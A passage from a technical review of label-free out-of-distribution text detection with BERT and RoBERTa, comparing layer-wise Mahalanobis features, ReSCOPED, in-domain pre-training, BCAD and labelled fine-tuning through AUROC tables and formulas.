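| 4 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 67.4 | 69.8 | 60.9 | 57.8 |
| 5 | 74.2 | 63.5 | 56.3 | 56.2 | 58.2 | 67.2 | 62.8 | 57.1 |
| 6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 58.2 | 55.5 | 61.9 | 67.8 | 62.3 | 56.7 |
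| 7 | 85.8 | 83.6 | 62.3 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 67.5 | 63.0 | 56.4 |
| 8 | 82.9 | 78.7 | 61.6 | 58.9 | 57.6 | 67.7 | 55.8 | 56.0 |
| 9 | 85.5 | 84.2 | 56.8 | 58.3 | 50.7 | 67.2 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| 10 | 87.7 | 79.6 | 56.6 | 53.8 | 52.1 | 68.4 | 55.4 | 56.2 |
| 11 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 57.3 | 51.6 | 66.3 | 68.8 | 59.0 | 55.5 |
| 12 | 92.7 | 89.8 | 61.5 | 53.4 | 81.7 | 87.8 | 60.2 | 51.6 |

On SST, the cross-corpus test, the top layer is best in all four columns. With the marker, AUROC mostly rises from the bottom layer to the top. With averaging, it drops sharply just below the top layer. BERT's AUROC falls from 81.7% at layer 12 to 52.1% at layer 10, which is close to chance.

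CLINC150 shows no such pattern. BERT does best at layer 7 with the marker and layer 1 with averaging, while RoBERTa does best at layers 8 and 2, respectively. These results are hard to reconcile with the division of labour between layers, because CLINC150's OOD queries differ from the in-domain ones mainly in meaning, so we would expect the upper layers to do best.

The differences between layers on CLINC150 are also small and irregular. With the marker, BERT scores 60.4%, 54.3% and 61.9% at layers 2, 3 and 4, and its top layer scores within a point of its best layer. For a test set of this size, an AUROC near 60% has a standard error of about one point, so the exact position of the best layer probably means little. Only 17 of the 48 CLINC150 results beat the word-frequency baseline (58.5%).

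### Why can't the developer choose a layer in advance?

Suppose a developer builds one detector on a layer that records mainly the style of a text and another on a layer that records mainly its topic. At the usual threshold, both raise false alarms on 5% of in-domain texts. The in-domain data doesn't show which will catch more OOD inputs, because that depends on inputs the developer hasn't seen. For a banking assistant, the style detector will do better if users send image captions, and the topic detector will do better if they send algebra questions in the usual style.

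The best single layer in these experiments was therefore chosen in hindsight, using the OOD test texts. With the marker, a developer who picked one of BERT's layers at random would average 78.1% on SST, compared with 92.7% for the best layer. Using all the layers removes the need to pick one.

The obvious way to combine the 12 layers' vectors is to join them end to end. This loses no information, but the result has 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers, so training a one-class SVM on it takes a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues also tried averaging the vectors across layers and taking the largest value of each coordinate, both of which require less computation. Neither method worked reliably. On CLINC150, both did worse than the best single layer of the same model. On SST, taking the largest values raised RoBERTa's AUROC from 89.8% to 93.2% but lowered BERT's from 92.7% to 67.2%.

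### From an ellipsoid to one distance per layer

The method that Xu and colleagues propose instead starts from the joined vector, Φ(x) = [z₁, …, z_L], where z_ℓ is the pooled vector at layer ℓ. They look for the smallest ellipsoid that contains most of the in-domain texts. If c is its centre and Σ is the matrix that gives its shape, the problem is to minimise

R² + (1/νn) ∑ᵢ ξᵢ, subject to (Φ(xᵢ) − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (Φ(xᵢ) − c) ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

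This is support vector data description with an ellipsoid instead of a sphere. With 9,216 coordinates, Σ has about 42 million free entries, far too many to optimise. Two simplifications make the problem manageable.

The first is to assume that Σ is block-diagonal, with a separate block Σ_ℓ for each layer and zeros everywhere else. The squared distance then splits into a sum over layers:

∑_ℓ (z_ℓ − c_ℓ)ᵀ Σ_ℓ⁻¹ (z_ℓ − c_ℓ).

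The second is to stop optimising the centres and shapes. The sample mean μ_ℓ of the in-domain vectors at each layer replaces c_ℓ, and C_ℓ / w_ℓ replaces Σ_ℓ, where C_ℓ is the sample covariance matrix and w_ℓ is a single number that makes the block larger or smaller. Dividing C_ℓ by w_ℓ multiplies its inverse by w_ℓ, so the squared distance becomes

I(x) = ∑_ℓ w_ℓ M_ℓ(x), with M_ℓ(x) = (z_ℓ − μ_ℓ)ᵀ C_ℓ⁻¹ (z_ℓ − μ_ℓ).

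Each M_ℓ is the squared Mahalanobis distance at one layer. The 12 distances together are called the Mahalanobis distance features (MDF). Only their 12 weights still have to be learned, and the one-class SVM that learns them takes 12 numbers per text as input instead of 768 or 9,216.

For example, a model might have three layers of 768 coordinates each. At every layer, the squared distances of the training texts average about 768, because the method divides the squared deviation in each direction by that direction's variance, so each contributes about 1. A new text has squared distances of 760, 790 and 1,900. If the vectors are Gaussian, the squared distances have a standard deviation of about 39, so the first two are ordinary and the third is extreme. A detector that used only the first or second layer would accept the text. With equal weights of 1/3, the combined score is 1,150, far above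 768. With weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the score is only about 888, because the low weight on the third layer hides most of the anomaly.

Scaling each layer by its own covariance also makes distances comparable across layers. With Euclidean distances, a layer with large coordinates would dominate the sum even if it carried no useful signal.

The block-diagonal assumption treats the layers as uncorrelated, but neighbouring layers in a transformer usually have much in common because each layer updates the vectors from the layer below. An anomaly that persists across layers therefore counts several times, while an unusual relation between layers doesn't count at all. This happens in the two-coordinate example from the previous section if each coordinate stands for a layer with a single number. The correlation made (1, −1) far more unusual than (1, 1), but a block-diagonal matrix leaves that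 correlation out, so both points get a squared distance of 2.

### A gap in the printed optimisation

To find the weights, the paper by Xu and colleagues gives the following problem: minimise

½‖w‖² + R² + (1/νn) ∑ᵢ ξᵢ, subject to ∑_ℓ w_ℓ M_ℓ(xᵢ) ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

As printed, this optimisation problem has a useless solution in which every weight, R and every ξᵢ are zero, so every text scores zero, in-domain or not. Each constraint becomes 0 ≤ 0, and the objective is zero, which is its minimum because none of its terms can be negative. The original ellipsoid problem has the same defect, since enlarging Σ without limit shrinks all the distances towards zero. One way to fix the printed version is to require the weights to sum to 1. The weights should also be non-negative, because a negative weight would make a text look more normal the further it lay from the in-domain mean.

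Xu and colleagues describe the problem as a one-class SVM with a linear kernel. The standard one-class SVM avoids the zero solution because its −ρ term rewards moving the plane away from the origin, but it accepts texts on the far side of the plane from the origin. This is a problem with these features because the layer distances are all positive, near 768 for in-domain texts and usually larger for OOD texts. A standard linear one-class SVM trained on the raw distances would therefore rate the text with distances of 760, 790 and 1,900 as more normal than one with 768 at every layer.

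The reported AUROCs are far above 50%, so the detector that produced them must have differed from both versions. Reversing the sign of the score would be enough, as would using a Gaussian kernel, which can draw a closed boundary around the in-domain distances. We can't tell how much the learned weights contributed to the results without knowing which detector was used.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the method automatically determines which layers are important, but it learns the weights from in-domain texts alone, so a large weight may not mean that a layer is good at detecting OOD texts. If the weights have to sum to 1, minimising R² favours layers at which few in-domain texts have large distances. These layers give in-domain texts steady scores, but they may not be the ones that react to OOD texts.

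### What does MDF gain on frozen models?

The table compares the AUROC (in percent) of MDF with that of the other frozen-model detectors Xu and colleagues tested. EDF is MDF with Euclidean distances.

| Detector | SST: BERT | SST: RoBERTa | CLINC150: BERT | CLINC150: RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer, either pooling | 92.7 | 89.8 | 64.6 | 59.9 |
| Best single layer, token average | 81.7 | 87.8 | 64.6 | 59.9 |
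| Average of all layers | 81.8 | 91.0 | 62.9 | 57.1 |
| Maximum over all layers | 67.2 | 93.2 | 63.0 | 54.9 |
| EDF | 90.1 | 99.5 | 55.3 | 56.9 |
| MDF | 93.3 | 99.8 | 76.7 | 78.6 |

MDF has the highest AUROC in every column. The paper reports that MDF beats the best single layer by 7.1 points on SST and 14.0 points on CLINC150, but both figures compare MDF on RoBERTa with the best layer of BERT. When the model is the same, MDF gains 0.6 points on SST and 12.1 on CLINC150 with BERT, and 10.0 and 18.7 with RoBERTa. The 0.6-point gain also compares two kinds of pooling, because MDF used token averages and BERT's best layer on SST used the marker. When both use averages, the gain is 11.6 points.

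For BERT on SST, the best single layer has an AUOUT of 91.7% and MDF has 89.1%, which contradicts the paper's claim that MDF is better on all four of its measures.

MDF improves detection on CLINC150, but the detector is still weak. AUOUT rises from 26.7% to 38.2% with BERT and from 22.7% to 42.6% with RoBERTa. A random score would get about 18%. MDF flags the algebra question that the single-layer detector accepted, but it places another OOD query, "what oil is best for chicken", among the most normal quarter of the test queries. Xu and colleagues suspect that the detectors confuse this query with requests for recipes.

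MDF uses Mahalanobis distances from all the layers, while the single-layer detectors apply a one-class SVM directly to one layer's hidden vector. Comparing MDF with EDF, which uses Euclidean distances instead, gives some idea of which difference matters more. On CLINC150, EDF does worse than the best single layer, and switching to Mahalanobis distances adds 21.4 points for BERT and 21.7 for RoBERTa. On SST, RoBERTa already reaches 99.5% with EDF, so Mahalanobis distances add almost nothing.

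There is no comparison of MDF with the Mahalanobis distance at a single layer. If the single-layer distance did as well, there would be no reason to combine layers.

### One Mahalanobis distance on frozen BERT

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) provide a close substitute in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They focus mostly on larger models but also tested frozen BERT on SST and CLINC150. They averaged the hidden states of all tokens into one vector and computed one squared Mahalanobis distance, using only unlabelled in-domain texts. They added 10⁻⁴ to every variance to keep the covariance matrix invertible. They don't name the layer in their description of the BERT vectors.

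| Detector on frozen BERT | CLINC150: AUROC, % | CLINC150: AUOUT, % | SST: AUROC, % | SST: AUOUT, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDF, 12 distances | 76.7 | 38.2 | 93.3 | 89.1 |
| One Mahalanobis distance | 79.1 | 44.7 | 96.5 | 95.3 |
| ReSCOPED | 81.5 | 46.3 | 80.2 | 77.8 |
| EC-NNK-Means | 67.2 | 28.9 | – | – |

The single distance does better than MDF on both tests. This strongly suggests that the covariance matrix, rather than the combination of layers, accounts for most of MDF's gain on CLINC150. However, the comparison is not controlled, because Barkley and colleagues copied the MDF figures from the 2021 paper. The two detectors may differ in regularisation and other details, which could explain differences of two or three points. A controlled comparison would require computing the single-layer distance at each of the 12 layers with the same code as MDF.

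The result for EC-NNK-Means, the soft-clustering method described earlier, fits the same pattern. Its earlier CLINC150 score relied on an encoder trained with labels. Without that encoder, EC-NNK-Means reaches only 67.2%, close to the best single-layer SVM. Apart from ReSCOPED, every detector in these two tables that uses no covariance matrix scores between 54% and 68% on CLINC150 with a frozen model.

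ReSCOPED, the detector that Barkley and colleagues introduce, examines the in-domain data locally and doesn't fit one cloud to all of it. It trains a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise, on the in-domain vectors. From the trained network one can estimate s(z), the direction in which the density of in-domain vectors rises fastest near z. The steeper the rise, the longer the vector s(z). A second quantity, κ(z), measures the local curvature by how quickly s changes around z. The detector then computes

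T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z).

For a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, s(z) = −z and κ(z) = d, so T(z) = ‖z‖²/d. Most samples lie about √d from the centre, so their T is close to 1. At the centre, T is 0 and the density is highest, but in many dimensions almost no samples fall nearby. ReSCOPED therefore scores a text by how rare its value of T is among the in-domain texts. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it can flag values that are too low as well as too high.

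On frozen BERT, the more elaborate ReSCOPED scores 2.4 points higher than the single Mahalanobis distance on CLINC150 but 16.3 points lower on SST. Barkley and colleagues conclude that neither detector is consistently better on a weak representation. They chose ReSCOPED's main parameter, the amount of noise, using two image datasets and kept the same value for every test, so a different value might have worked better on these texts.

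The same paper reports detection accuracy, the share of correct decisions at the best threshold, but the comparison with MDF on this measure is misleading because the two sets of figures seem to be calculated differently. On CLINC150, the single distance has 82.8% and MDF has 71.1%. The new figures appear to count all queries equally. Since 81.8% of the test queries are in-domain, accepting every query would already give 81.8% accuracy, which is exactly the figure for EC-NNK-Means. The 2021 figures can't count all queries equally, because some are below 60%, so they presumably average the accuracy on the two classes.

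### Combining scores after fine-tuning

*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023), a larger study, reaches a more favourable conclusion about using all the layers, though for models fine-tuned with labels. It runs cross-corpus tests on more than 180 pairs of datasets in English, French, German and Spanish, with one dataset in each pair serving as in-domain and the other supplying the OOD texts. The researchers fine-tuned several versions of BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa as classifiers on the in-domain labels, then computed an anomaly score at every layer.

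The experiments used three kinds of layer score. The first was the Mahalanobis distance to each class. The second was the largest cosine similarity between the new text and any training text, a nearest-neighbour score that compares only the directions of the vectors. The third, integrated rank-weighted (IRW) depth, projects all the vectors onto random lines. On each line, it finds the share of training texts on each side of the new text and keeps the smaller one, then averages these shares over all the lines. The average is near one half for a text in the middle of the training texts and near zero for a text outside them.

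These scores give each text a profile across the layers, or one profile per class for the Mahalanobis distance and IRW depth. Averaging is the simplest way to reduce a profile to one number. Alternatively, a second anomaly detector, trained on the profiles of in-domain texts, can score each new profile. If there are several classes, the final score is the lowest across them.

The second detector can be an isolation forest, which builds many decision trees from the in-domain profiles. Each tree repeatedly picks a layer and a cut-off value at random and splits the profiles there, until every profile is alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth. An unusual profile usually ends up alone after only a few splits. In the example with distances of 760, 790 and 1,900, any split on the third layer would put the text on the high side, where few in-domain texts remain. Multiplying all the scores at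 one layer by a constant doesn't change the result, so a layer with large numbers can't dominate. But the forest can't measure how far a value lies outside the training range. If no in-domain text had a distance above 950 at the third layer, distances of 1,000 and 1,900 are treated the same.

An older method combines the hidden vectors before computing any score. Colombo and colleagues had proposed it in 2022, and the researchers reran it as a baseline. It uses power means, which for each coordinate of the L layer vectors take the form

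((z₁ᵖ + … + z_Lᵖ) / L)^(1/p).

The power mean equals the ordinary average when p = 1 and, for positive values, approaches the maximum as p grows, so it extends the two simple combinations that failed for Xu and colleagues.

The table shows the average AUROC over all pairs and models. The last column uses the best single layer for each pair, chosen in hindsight.

| Layer score | Last layer | Power means | Average of layer scores | Isolation forest | Best second detector | Best layer in hindsight |
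|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, per class | 92% | 80% | 74% | 94% | 94% (isolation forest) | 95% |
| Cosine similarity | 92% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 99% (IRW depth) | 97% |
| IRW depth, per class | 66% | 74% | 84% | 89% | 89% (isolation forest) | 90% |

With Mahalanobis distances, averaging the layers gives a much lower AUROC than using the last layer alone (74% against 92%), possibly because a class with few training texts has a badly estimated covariance matrix, which can produce distances at some layers so large that they dominate the average. The isolation forest avoids this, but it gains only 2 points over the last layer, and even choosing the best layer in hindsight would gain only 3. These gains are small compared with the variation between pairs, where AUROC had a standard deviation of about 10 points.

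The isolation forest helped with all three scores. IRW depth was the best second detector for cosine similarities but a poor one for Mahalanobis distances, where it lowered the AUROC to 81%. Without OOD examples, a developer can't test which combination works, so the forest's consistency is an advantage.

*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* also confirms that the useful layers depend on the OOD texts. The paper measures how much each layer of a BERT classifier trained on an emotion dataset contributed to the isolation forest's decisions. The important layers differed between OOD texts from RTE and those from 20 Newsgroups, and the last layer was not the most useful in either case.

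It is uncertain how much of this applies to a frozen model. Training on labels changes the representation and tends to make the last layer separate the classes. The method also relies on classes when it combines the scores. Combining them class by class gave an AUROC of 94%, compared with 75% when a single isolation forest received the Mahalanobis distances for all layers and classes at once. A label-free detector has only one distance per layer, so the 75% result doesn't directly apply to it, but it can't combine scores class by class either.

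### A comparison with image models

In image models, the last layer is usually a safer choice. In the same 2023 study, combining layers of a vision transformer fine-tuned on small photographs brought no improvement over using the last one. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) examined seven kinds of pre-trained vision models with ImageNet as the in-domain data, and most of them also did best at or near the final layer. Averaging the scores of three to six well-chosen layers helped some models, especially versions of CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions. Models trained on image labels hardly improved, and some larger models got worse as more layers were averaged.

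Meza De la Jara and colleagues choose the layers without OOD examples. They list candidate sets of layers, each including the last layer, and average the layers' scores within each set for every image in an unlabelled in-domain sample. Then they pick the set whose averaged scores have the lowest entropy, meaning the scores are concentrated in the fewest histogram bins. For one CLIP model, this reduced the average FPR95 across four OOD collections from 45.6% to 29.0%. For another, the average fell from 42.3% to 30.7%, but FPR95 on one collection rose from 37.4% to 45.6%.

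The method needs the names of the in-domain classes, so it isn't label-free in the sense used here. Its criterion, like MDF's optimisation as printed, favours scores that vary little among in-domain inputs. A score that is the same for every input would satisfy both perfectly but detect nothing. Requiring the last layer in every set makes that extreme unlikely, but adding a layer whose scores barely vary can still lower the entropy without adding information.

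### Training scores are too low

Any method that learns to combine layers needs example layer scores from in-domain texts. Xu and colleagues train their one-class SVM on the distances of the same texts they use to estimate the means and covariance matrices. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* also uses the scores of the training texts as its reference profiles. New in-domain texts will score higher than the training texts, because the mean and covariance matrix fit the training texts more closely.

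One can calculate the size of the effect for Gaussian vectors. With d coordinates and n training texts, the squared distances of the training texts average d(n − 1)/n, which is about 768 for BERT whatever the value of n. For a new text from the same distribution, the expected squared distance is

d · (1 + 1/n) · (n − 1)/(n − d − 2).

With the 15,000 training queries of CLINC150, this is about 810, only 5% higher. With 2,000 texts it is about 1,250, so a boundary drawn tightly around the training distances would reject almost every new in-domain text. The false-alarm rate would be far above the intended 5%, although the AUROC may hardly change because OOD texts score higher too.

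For cosine similarity, the problem can be worse. Unless the detector leaves a training text out of the comparison, that text is its own nearest neighbour, with a similarity of exactly 1 at every layer. No new text would have such a profile. This makes the best cosine results in the 2023 study hard to interpret, including an average AUROC of 100% with no measurable variation across all its French pairs. A developer can avoid the problem by splitting the in-domain texts into three parts: one to estimate the means and covariance matrices, one to learn how to combine the layer scores, and one to set the threshold.

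## Does further training on unlabelled in-domain text help?

When the transformer is frozen, MDF uses the in-domain texts only to estimate means, covariance matrices and layer weights. A developer can also train the transformer on these texts so that its hidden states fit the domain better. In 2021, Xu and colleagues tried two ways of doing this without task labels.

### IMLM and BCAD

In-domain masked language modelling (IMLM) continues BERT's original pre-training on the in-domain texts. It hides some of the tokens in each text (15% in BERT's standard recipe) and adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts them better from the rest. If M is the set of hidden positions, the loss for one text is

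L = −∑_{i∈M} log p(xᵢ | visible tokens).

Training might hide "savings" in the query "move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking", and the loss falls as the model gives that word a higher probability. The developer then discards the word-prediction layer, runs the in-domain texts through the adapted model, and computes new means and covariance matrices for MDF.

Xu and colleagues expected IMLM to concentrate the in-domain vectors. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Mahalanobis distance ignores any shrinkage that affects all texts alike. If training replaced every vector z with Az for some invertible matrix A, the covariance matrix would become ACAᵀ, and the A's would cancel:

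(Az − Aμ)ᵀ (ACAᵀ)⁻¹ (Az − Aμ) = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ).

IMLM can therefore help only if it changes in-domain and OOD texts differently.

The other procedure, binary classification with an auxiliary dataset (BCAD), trains the model to tell in-domain texts from general public text. The public text comes from English Wikipedia and BooksCorpus, the two sources that BERT and RoBERTa share in their pre-training. Xu and colleagues split it into sentences and sampled as many as there were in-domain texts, so 15,000 for CLINC150. They added a classification layer on top of the transformer and trained both together to minimise

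L = −∑_{x∈D} log p(x) − ∑_{x∈P} log(1 − p(x)),

where D is the in-domain data, P is the public sample and p(x) is the predicted probability that x is in-domain. For scoring, they dropped the classification layer and computed MDF from the hidden states, as with IMLM.

### Is BCAD still limited to in-domain data?

BCAD is a borderline case because it uses public sentences in place of OOD examples. It resembles outlier exposure (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2019), which trains a detector on auxiliary examples that differ from the OOD inputs it will later receive. For a classifier, outlier exposure adds a loss term that pushes the predicted probabilities towards equality on the auxiliary examples. BCAD has only two classes and discards the classifier after training, but both methods depend on the training carrying over to other OOD inputs.

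Xu and colleagues' claim that the public sentences reveal nothing about the OOD test texts is doubtful for one part of the SST test. A quarter of the OOD texts in that test come from RTE, which Uppaal and colleagues list as drawn from news and Wikipedia. BCAD may therefore have trained on negative examples very similar to some of the test texts. This objection applies less to the CLINC150 results, because crowd workers wrote that dataset's OOD queries in the style of requests to an assistant.

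### How much did the two procedures gain?

The table shows the AUROC of MDF before and after training, with AUOUT for CLINC150.

| Training before MDF | SST: BERT | SST: RoBERTa | CLINC150: BERT | CLINC150: RoBERTa | CLINC150 AUOUT: BERT | CLINC150 AUOUT: RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 93.3 | 99.8 | 76.7 | 78.6 | 38.2 | 42.6 |
| IMLM | 93.6 | 99.9 | 77.8 | 80.1 | 39.1 | 44.9 |
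| BCAD | 97.0 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 80.5 | 47.4 | 49.4 |
| IMLM and BCAD | 98.1 | 99.9 | 82.1 | 84.4 | 47.6 | 59.9 |

IMLM alone adds very little. On SST it adds 0.3 points for BERT and 0.1 for RoBERTa, and on CLINC150 it adds 1.1 and 1.5 points respectively. An AUROC near 80% on the CLINC150 test set has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Comparing two detectors on the same queries is more precise, but results also vary between training runs, and the paper reports only one figure for each setting.

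BCAD helps more with BERT (3.7 points on SST and 4.5 on CLINC150) than with RoBERTa. Xu and colleagues say that each procedure improves detection on its own, but BCAD lowers RoBERTa's AUROC on SST from 99.8% to 99.2%. With BCAD, the detector wrongly orders 0.8% of pairs of in-domain and OOD texts, up from 0.2%.

The largest improvement comes from using both IMLM and BCAD with RoBERTa on CLINC150. AUROC rises by 5.8 points, although the separate gains add up to only 3.4, and AUOUT rises from 42.6% to 59.9%. Perhaps IMLM gives BCAD a better starting point. But with BERT the combined gain is no larger than the sum of the separate gains, so without repeated runs it's hard to know whether the effect is real.

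How the frozen detector is built can matter as much as this training. Barkley and colleagues computed a single Mahalanobis distance on frozen BERT and scored 79.1% on CLINC150, higher than MDF after IMLM. Frozen large models have since scored higher than tuned BERT on this test.

### Why is BCAD's own classifier a poor detector?

BCAD trains a classifier to separate in-domain texts from other texts, and Xu and colleagues tried using its maximum softmax probability directly as the score. With BERT, this reached an AUROC of 68.5% on SST and 68.3% on CLINC150, while MDF reached 97.0% and 81.2% with the same model. With RoBERTa, the classifier's score reached 73.7% on SST and 62.1% on CLINC150.

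Part of the reason may be the score itself. With two classes, the maximum softmax probability gives

I(x) = −max(p(x), 1 − p(x)).

A text with p = 0.98 and a text with p = 0.02 both score −0.98. If Xu and colleagues applied the formula as they define it, the detector accepted the texts that the classifier was most certain were public text. The score 1 − p(x) would avoid this problem, but the paper gives no results for it. Xu and colleagues also tuned the temperature, which divides the classifier's outputs before they become probabilities. This couldn't have helped, because with two classes the temperature doesn't change the order of the scores, and AUROC depends only on order.

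Even with a better score, the classifier would have learned the wrong distinction for CLINC150. Almost any feature of a request to an assistant separates it from an encyclopaedia sentence, including its length and the use of "my" and "can you". The OOD query "how are my sports teams doing" also has features like these, so the classifier is likely to label it in-domain. Its decision also depends on a single direction in the top layer's vector, whereas MDF measures deviations in all 768 directions at every layer. The hidden states can still encode that a query is about sport even if the classifier doesn't use that information.

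### Training with labels

Two studies from 2023 seem to contradict these gains. Uppaal and colleagues compared frozen RoBERTa with versions they had fine-tuned on the in-domain data for 10 epochs, or passes through the data. They used three training objectives:

- cross-entropy, which trains a classifier to predict the class labels;
- task-adaptive pre-training, which runs three epochs of masked language modelling on the in-domain texts and then trains with cross-entropy;
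- supervised contrastive learning, which pulls texts of the same class together and pushes other texts away, combined with cross-entropy.

All three use labels, and so does the study's class-based Mahalanobis score. The study's only label-free detector is therefore the nearest-neighbour score on the frozen model. The table shows the FPR95 of this score for six of the study's nine tests.

| FPR95, % (in-domain → OOD) | Frozen | Cross-entropy | Task-adaptive | Supervised contrastive |
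|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → SST-2 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 0.0 | 41.0 | 45.5 | 39.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups → CLINC150 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups → IMDB film reviews | 1.9 | 29.2 | 22.7 | 23.4 |
| IMDB film reviews → SST-2 | 21.0 | 74.1 | 74.6 | 82.4 |
| News, some topics → other topics | 84.5 | 46.5 | 51.3 | 46.5 |

The frozen model was the best on all eight cross-corpus tests, with an FPR95 of 0% on six of them. It was the worst on the news test, where the OOD items come from the same website but cover other topics. Its nearest-neighbour AUROC there was 81.6%, compared with 92.5% after cross-entropy training, and its class-based Mahalanobis AUROC was 55.0%, compared with 87.7%. The paper's news results for cross-entropy and supervised contrastive learning are identical on all four measures for both scores, so one of the two rows may be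 a copying error.

The angles between vectors suggest why. In the frozen model, the average angle between the centres of two news classes was 3 degrees, and texts lay about 9 degrees from the centre of their own class. After one epoch of cross-entropy training, these angles were 89 and 34 degrees. This leaves gaps between the classes where texts on a new topic can lie. The gaps make detection worse on cross-corpus tests, because the in-domain texts no longer form one compact group separate from the other corpora.

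Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping training early, but this prevents little of the loss in detection performance. With 20 Newsgroups as in-domain data and RTE as OOD data, the nearest-neighbour FPR95 was 0% for the frozen model, 33.2% after one epoch of cross-entropy training and 41.0% after ten. Classification accuracy rose from 79.1% after the first epoch to 85.8% after the tenth. Training only the classification layer preserves detection because the hidden states don't change, but accuracy reached only about 61% after 100 epochs.

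### What does labelled training remove?

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, found the same trade-off on eight tests. Four involved background shift, such as short film reviews against long ones, or tweets against Wikipedia comments. The other four involved semantic shift, with new topics in the news or new requests to an assistant. After they fine-tuned RoBERTa on labels, the FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour score rose in all four background-shift tests, from an average of 28.7% to 81.0%, and fell in all four semantic-shift tests, from an average of 63.9% to 32.8%. On CLINC150, it fell from 70.7% to 13.5%.

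To find out what training had removed, they saved copies of a model while training it to classify the sentiment of SST-2 sentences. For each copy, they tested how well a simple classifier could recover two properties from the model's vectors: the length of the sentence, and whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words. Neither property helps to predict sentiment. As training went on, sentiment accuracy tended to rise while accuracy on both properties fell, and so did the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews. Losing information about length removes an obvious clue, because the IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and the SST-2 sentences 19.

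This evidence is correlational, so Chen and colleagues also tried to slow the loss of general features. If that loss causes the poor detection, training that preserves these features should improve detection.

| Average FPR95, %, class-based Mahalanobis | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 29.9 | 70.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0 | 33.9 |
| Optimiser that limits drift from the pre-trained weights | 78.4 | 33.1 |
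| Learning rate ten times higher for the classification layer | 76.2 | 31.6 |
| Classification layer first, then all weights | 60.3 | 41.6 |

All three remedies helped under background shift, which supports the explanation, but none performed nearly as well as the frozen model. The strongest one also lost some of the improvement under semantic shift.

Chen and colleagues got a better compromise by keeping both models. Their score, GNOME, standardises the Mahalanobis distance from each model and takes the average:

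I(x) = ½ [(M_pre(x) − m_pre) / s_pre + (M_ft(x) − m_ft) / s_ft].

M_pre and M_ft are the distances computed with the frozen and fine-tuned models, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of each distance on held-out in-domain texts. Without this normalization, the model with the larger distances would dominate the average. GNOME had an average FPR95 of 36.5% over the eight tests, compared with 50.3% for the frozen model alone and 57.4% for the fine-tuned one, but it requires running both models on every input. The formula would also work with a model tuned by IMLM or BCAD, but Chen and colleagues tested only labelled fine-tuning.

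They also cut FPR95 under semantic shift from 70.7% to 47.5% without any training, by replacing the frozen model's opening marker vector with an average of all token vectors from the first and last layers. The same change raised FPR95 under background shift from 29.9% to 36.0%. A developer should probably try different kinds of pooling before training anything.

### Do the findings conflict?

The table gives the change in AUROC, in points, relative to the frozen model. For the two 2023 studies, it uses their nearest-neighbour scores. The first column includes both cross-corpus and background-shift tests.

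| Training | Different corpus or background | Same domain, new topics or intents |
|---|---|---|
| IMLM (Xu and colleagues) | +0.1 to +0.3 | +1.1 to +1.5 |
| BCAD (Xu and colleagues) | −0.6 to +3.7 | +1.9 to +4.5 |
| Cross-entropy on labels (Uppaal and colleagues) | −2.7 to −10.2 | +10.9 |
| Fine-tuning on labels (Chen and colleagues) | −20.1 on average | +10.8 on average |

These results are compatible, because the large losses all follow training on labels, and both kinds of training help when the OOD texts come from the same domain. A plausible reason is that a classifier needs only the features that predict its labels, while a model that fills in hidden words needs grammar, vocabulary and topic, since any word might be hidden. BCAD falls between the two. It is a classification task, but telling film reviews from encyclopaedia sentences depends on style, as does cross-corpus detection.

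Neither 2023 study tested masked language modelling on its own, so neither shows whether IMLM harms detection. The closest evidence comes from Uppaal and colleagues, who ran cross-entropy training with and without three epochs of masked language modelling beforehand. Adding those epochs worsened the nearest-neighbour FPR95 on six of the nine tests, improved it on two and left it unchanged on one. Most of the changes were under five points, and the cross-entropy training that followed may have hidden any benefit.

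Work on larger models also suggests that the training objective matters. In a 2024 study of the LLaMA models, summarised in the survey by Yang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that the models detected OOD inputs well without fine-tuning and that in-domain fine-tuning could improve detection further. Fine-tuning that kept the models generating text generalised better, which Liu and colleagues attributed to its similarity to pre-training.

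### Replacing labels with clusters

Labelled training helps on same-domain tests because it gathers the in-domain texts into separate groups. A developer without labels can try to get the same effect by using a clustering algorithm to find the groups.

Contrastive learning provides the training signal. It makes two altered versions of each input and trains the model to place them close together and far from the other inputs. If zᵢ and zⱼ are the vectors of the two versions and s is their cosine similarity, the loss is

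ℓ(i, j) = −log [exp(s(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / ∑_{k≠i} exp(s(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ)],

where τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar of the other inputs. One drawback is that this also pushes apart different inputs with the same meaning, such as two requests to transfer money. Clustering can counteract that by marking inputs that belong together.

In *Towards textual out-of-domain detection without in-domain labels*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2021) combined the two for text. They report that their method clearly beat detectors based on word probabilities and could compete with the best detectors trained on labels. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reran the method on three datasets of requests to assistants, alongside a detector trained on labels.

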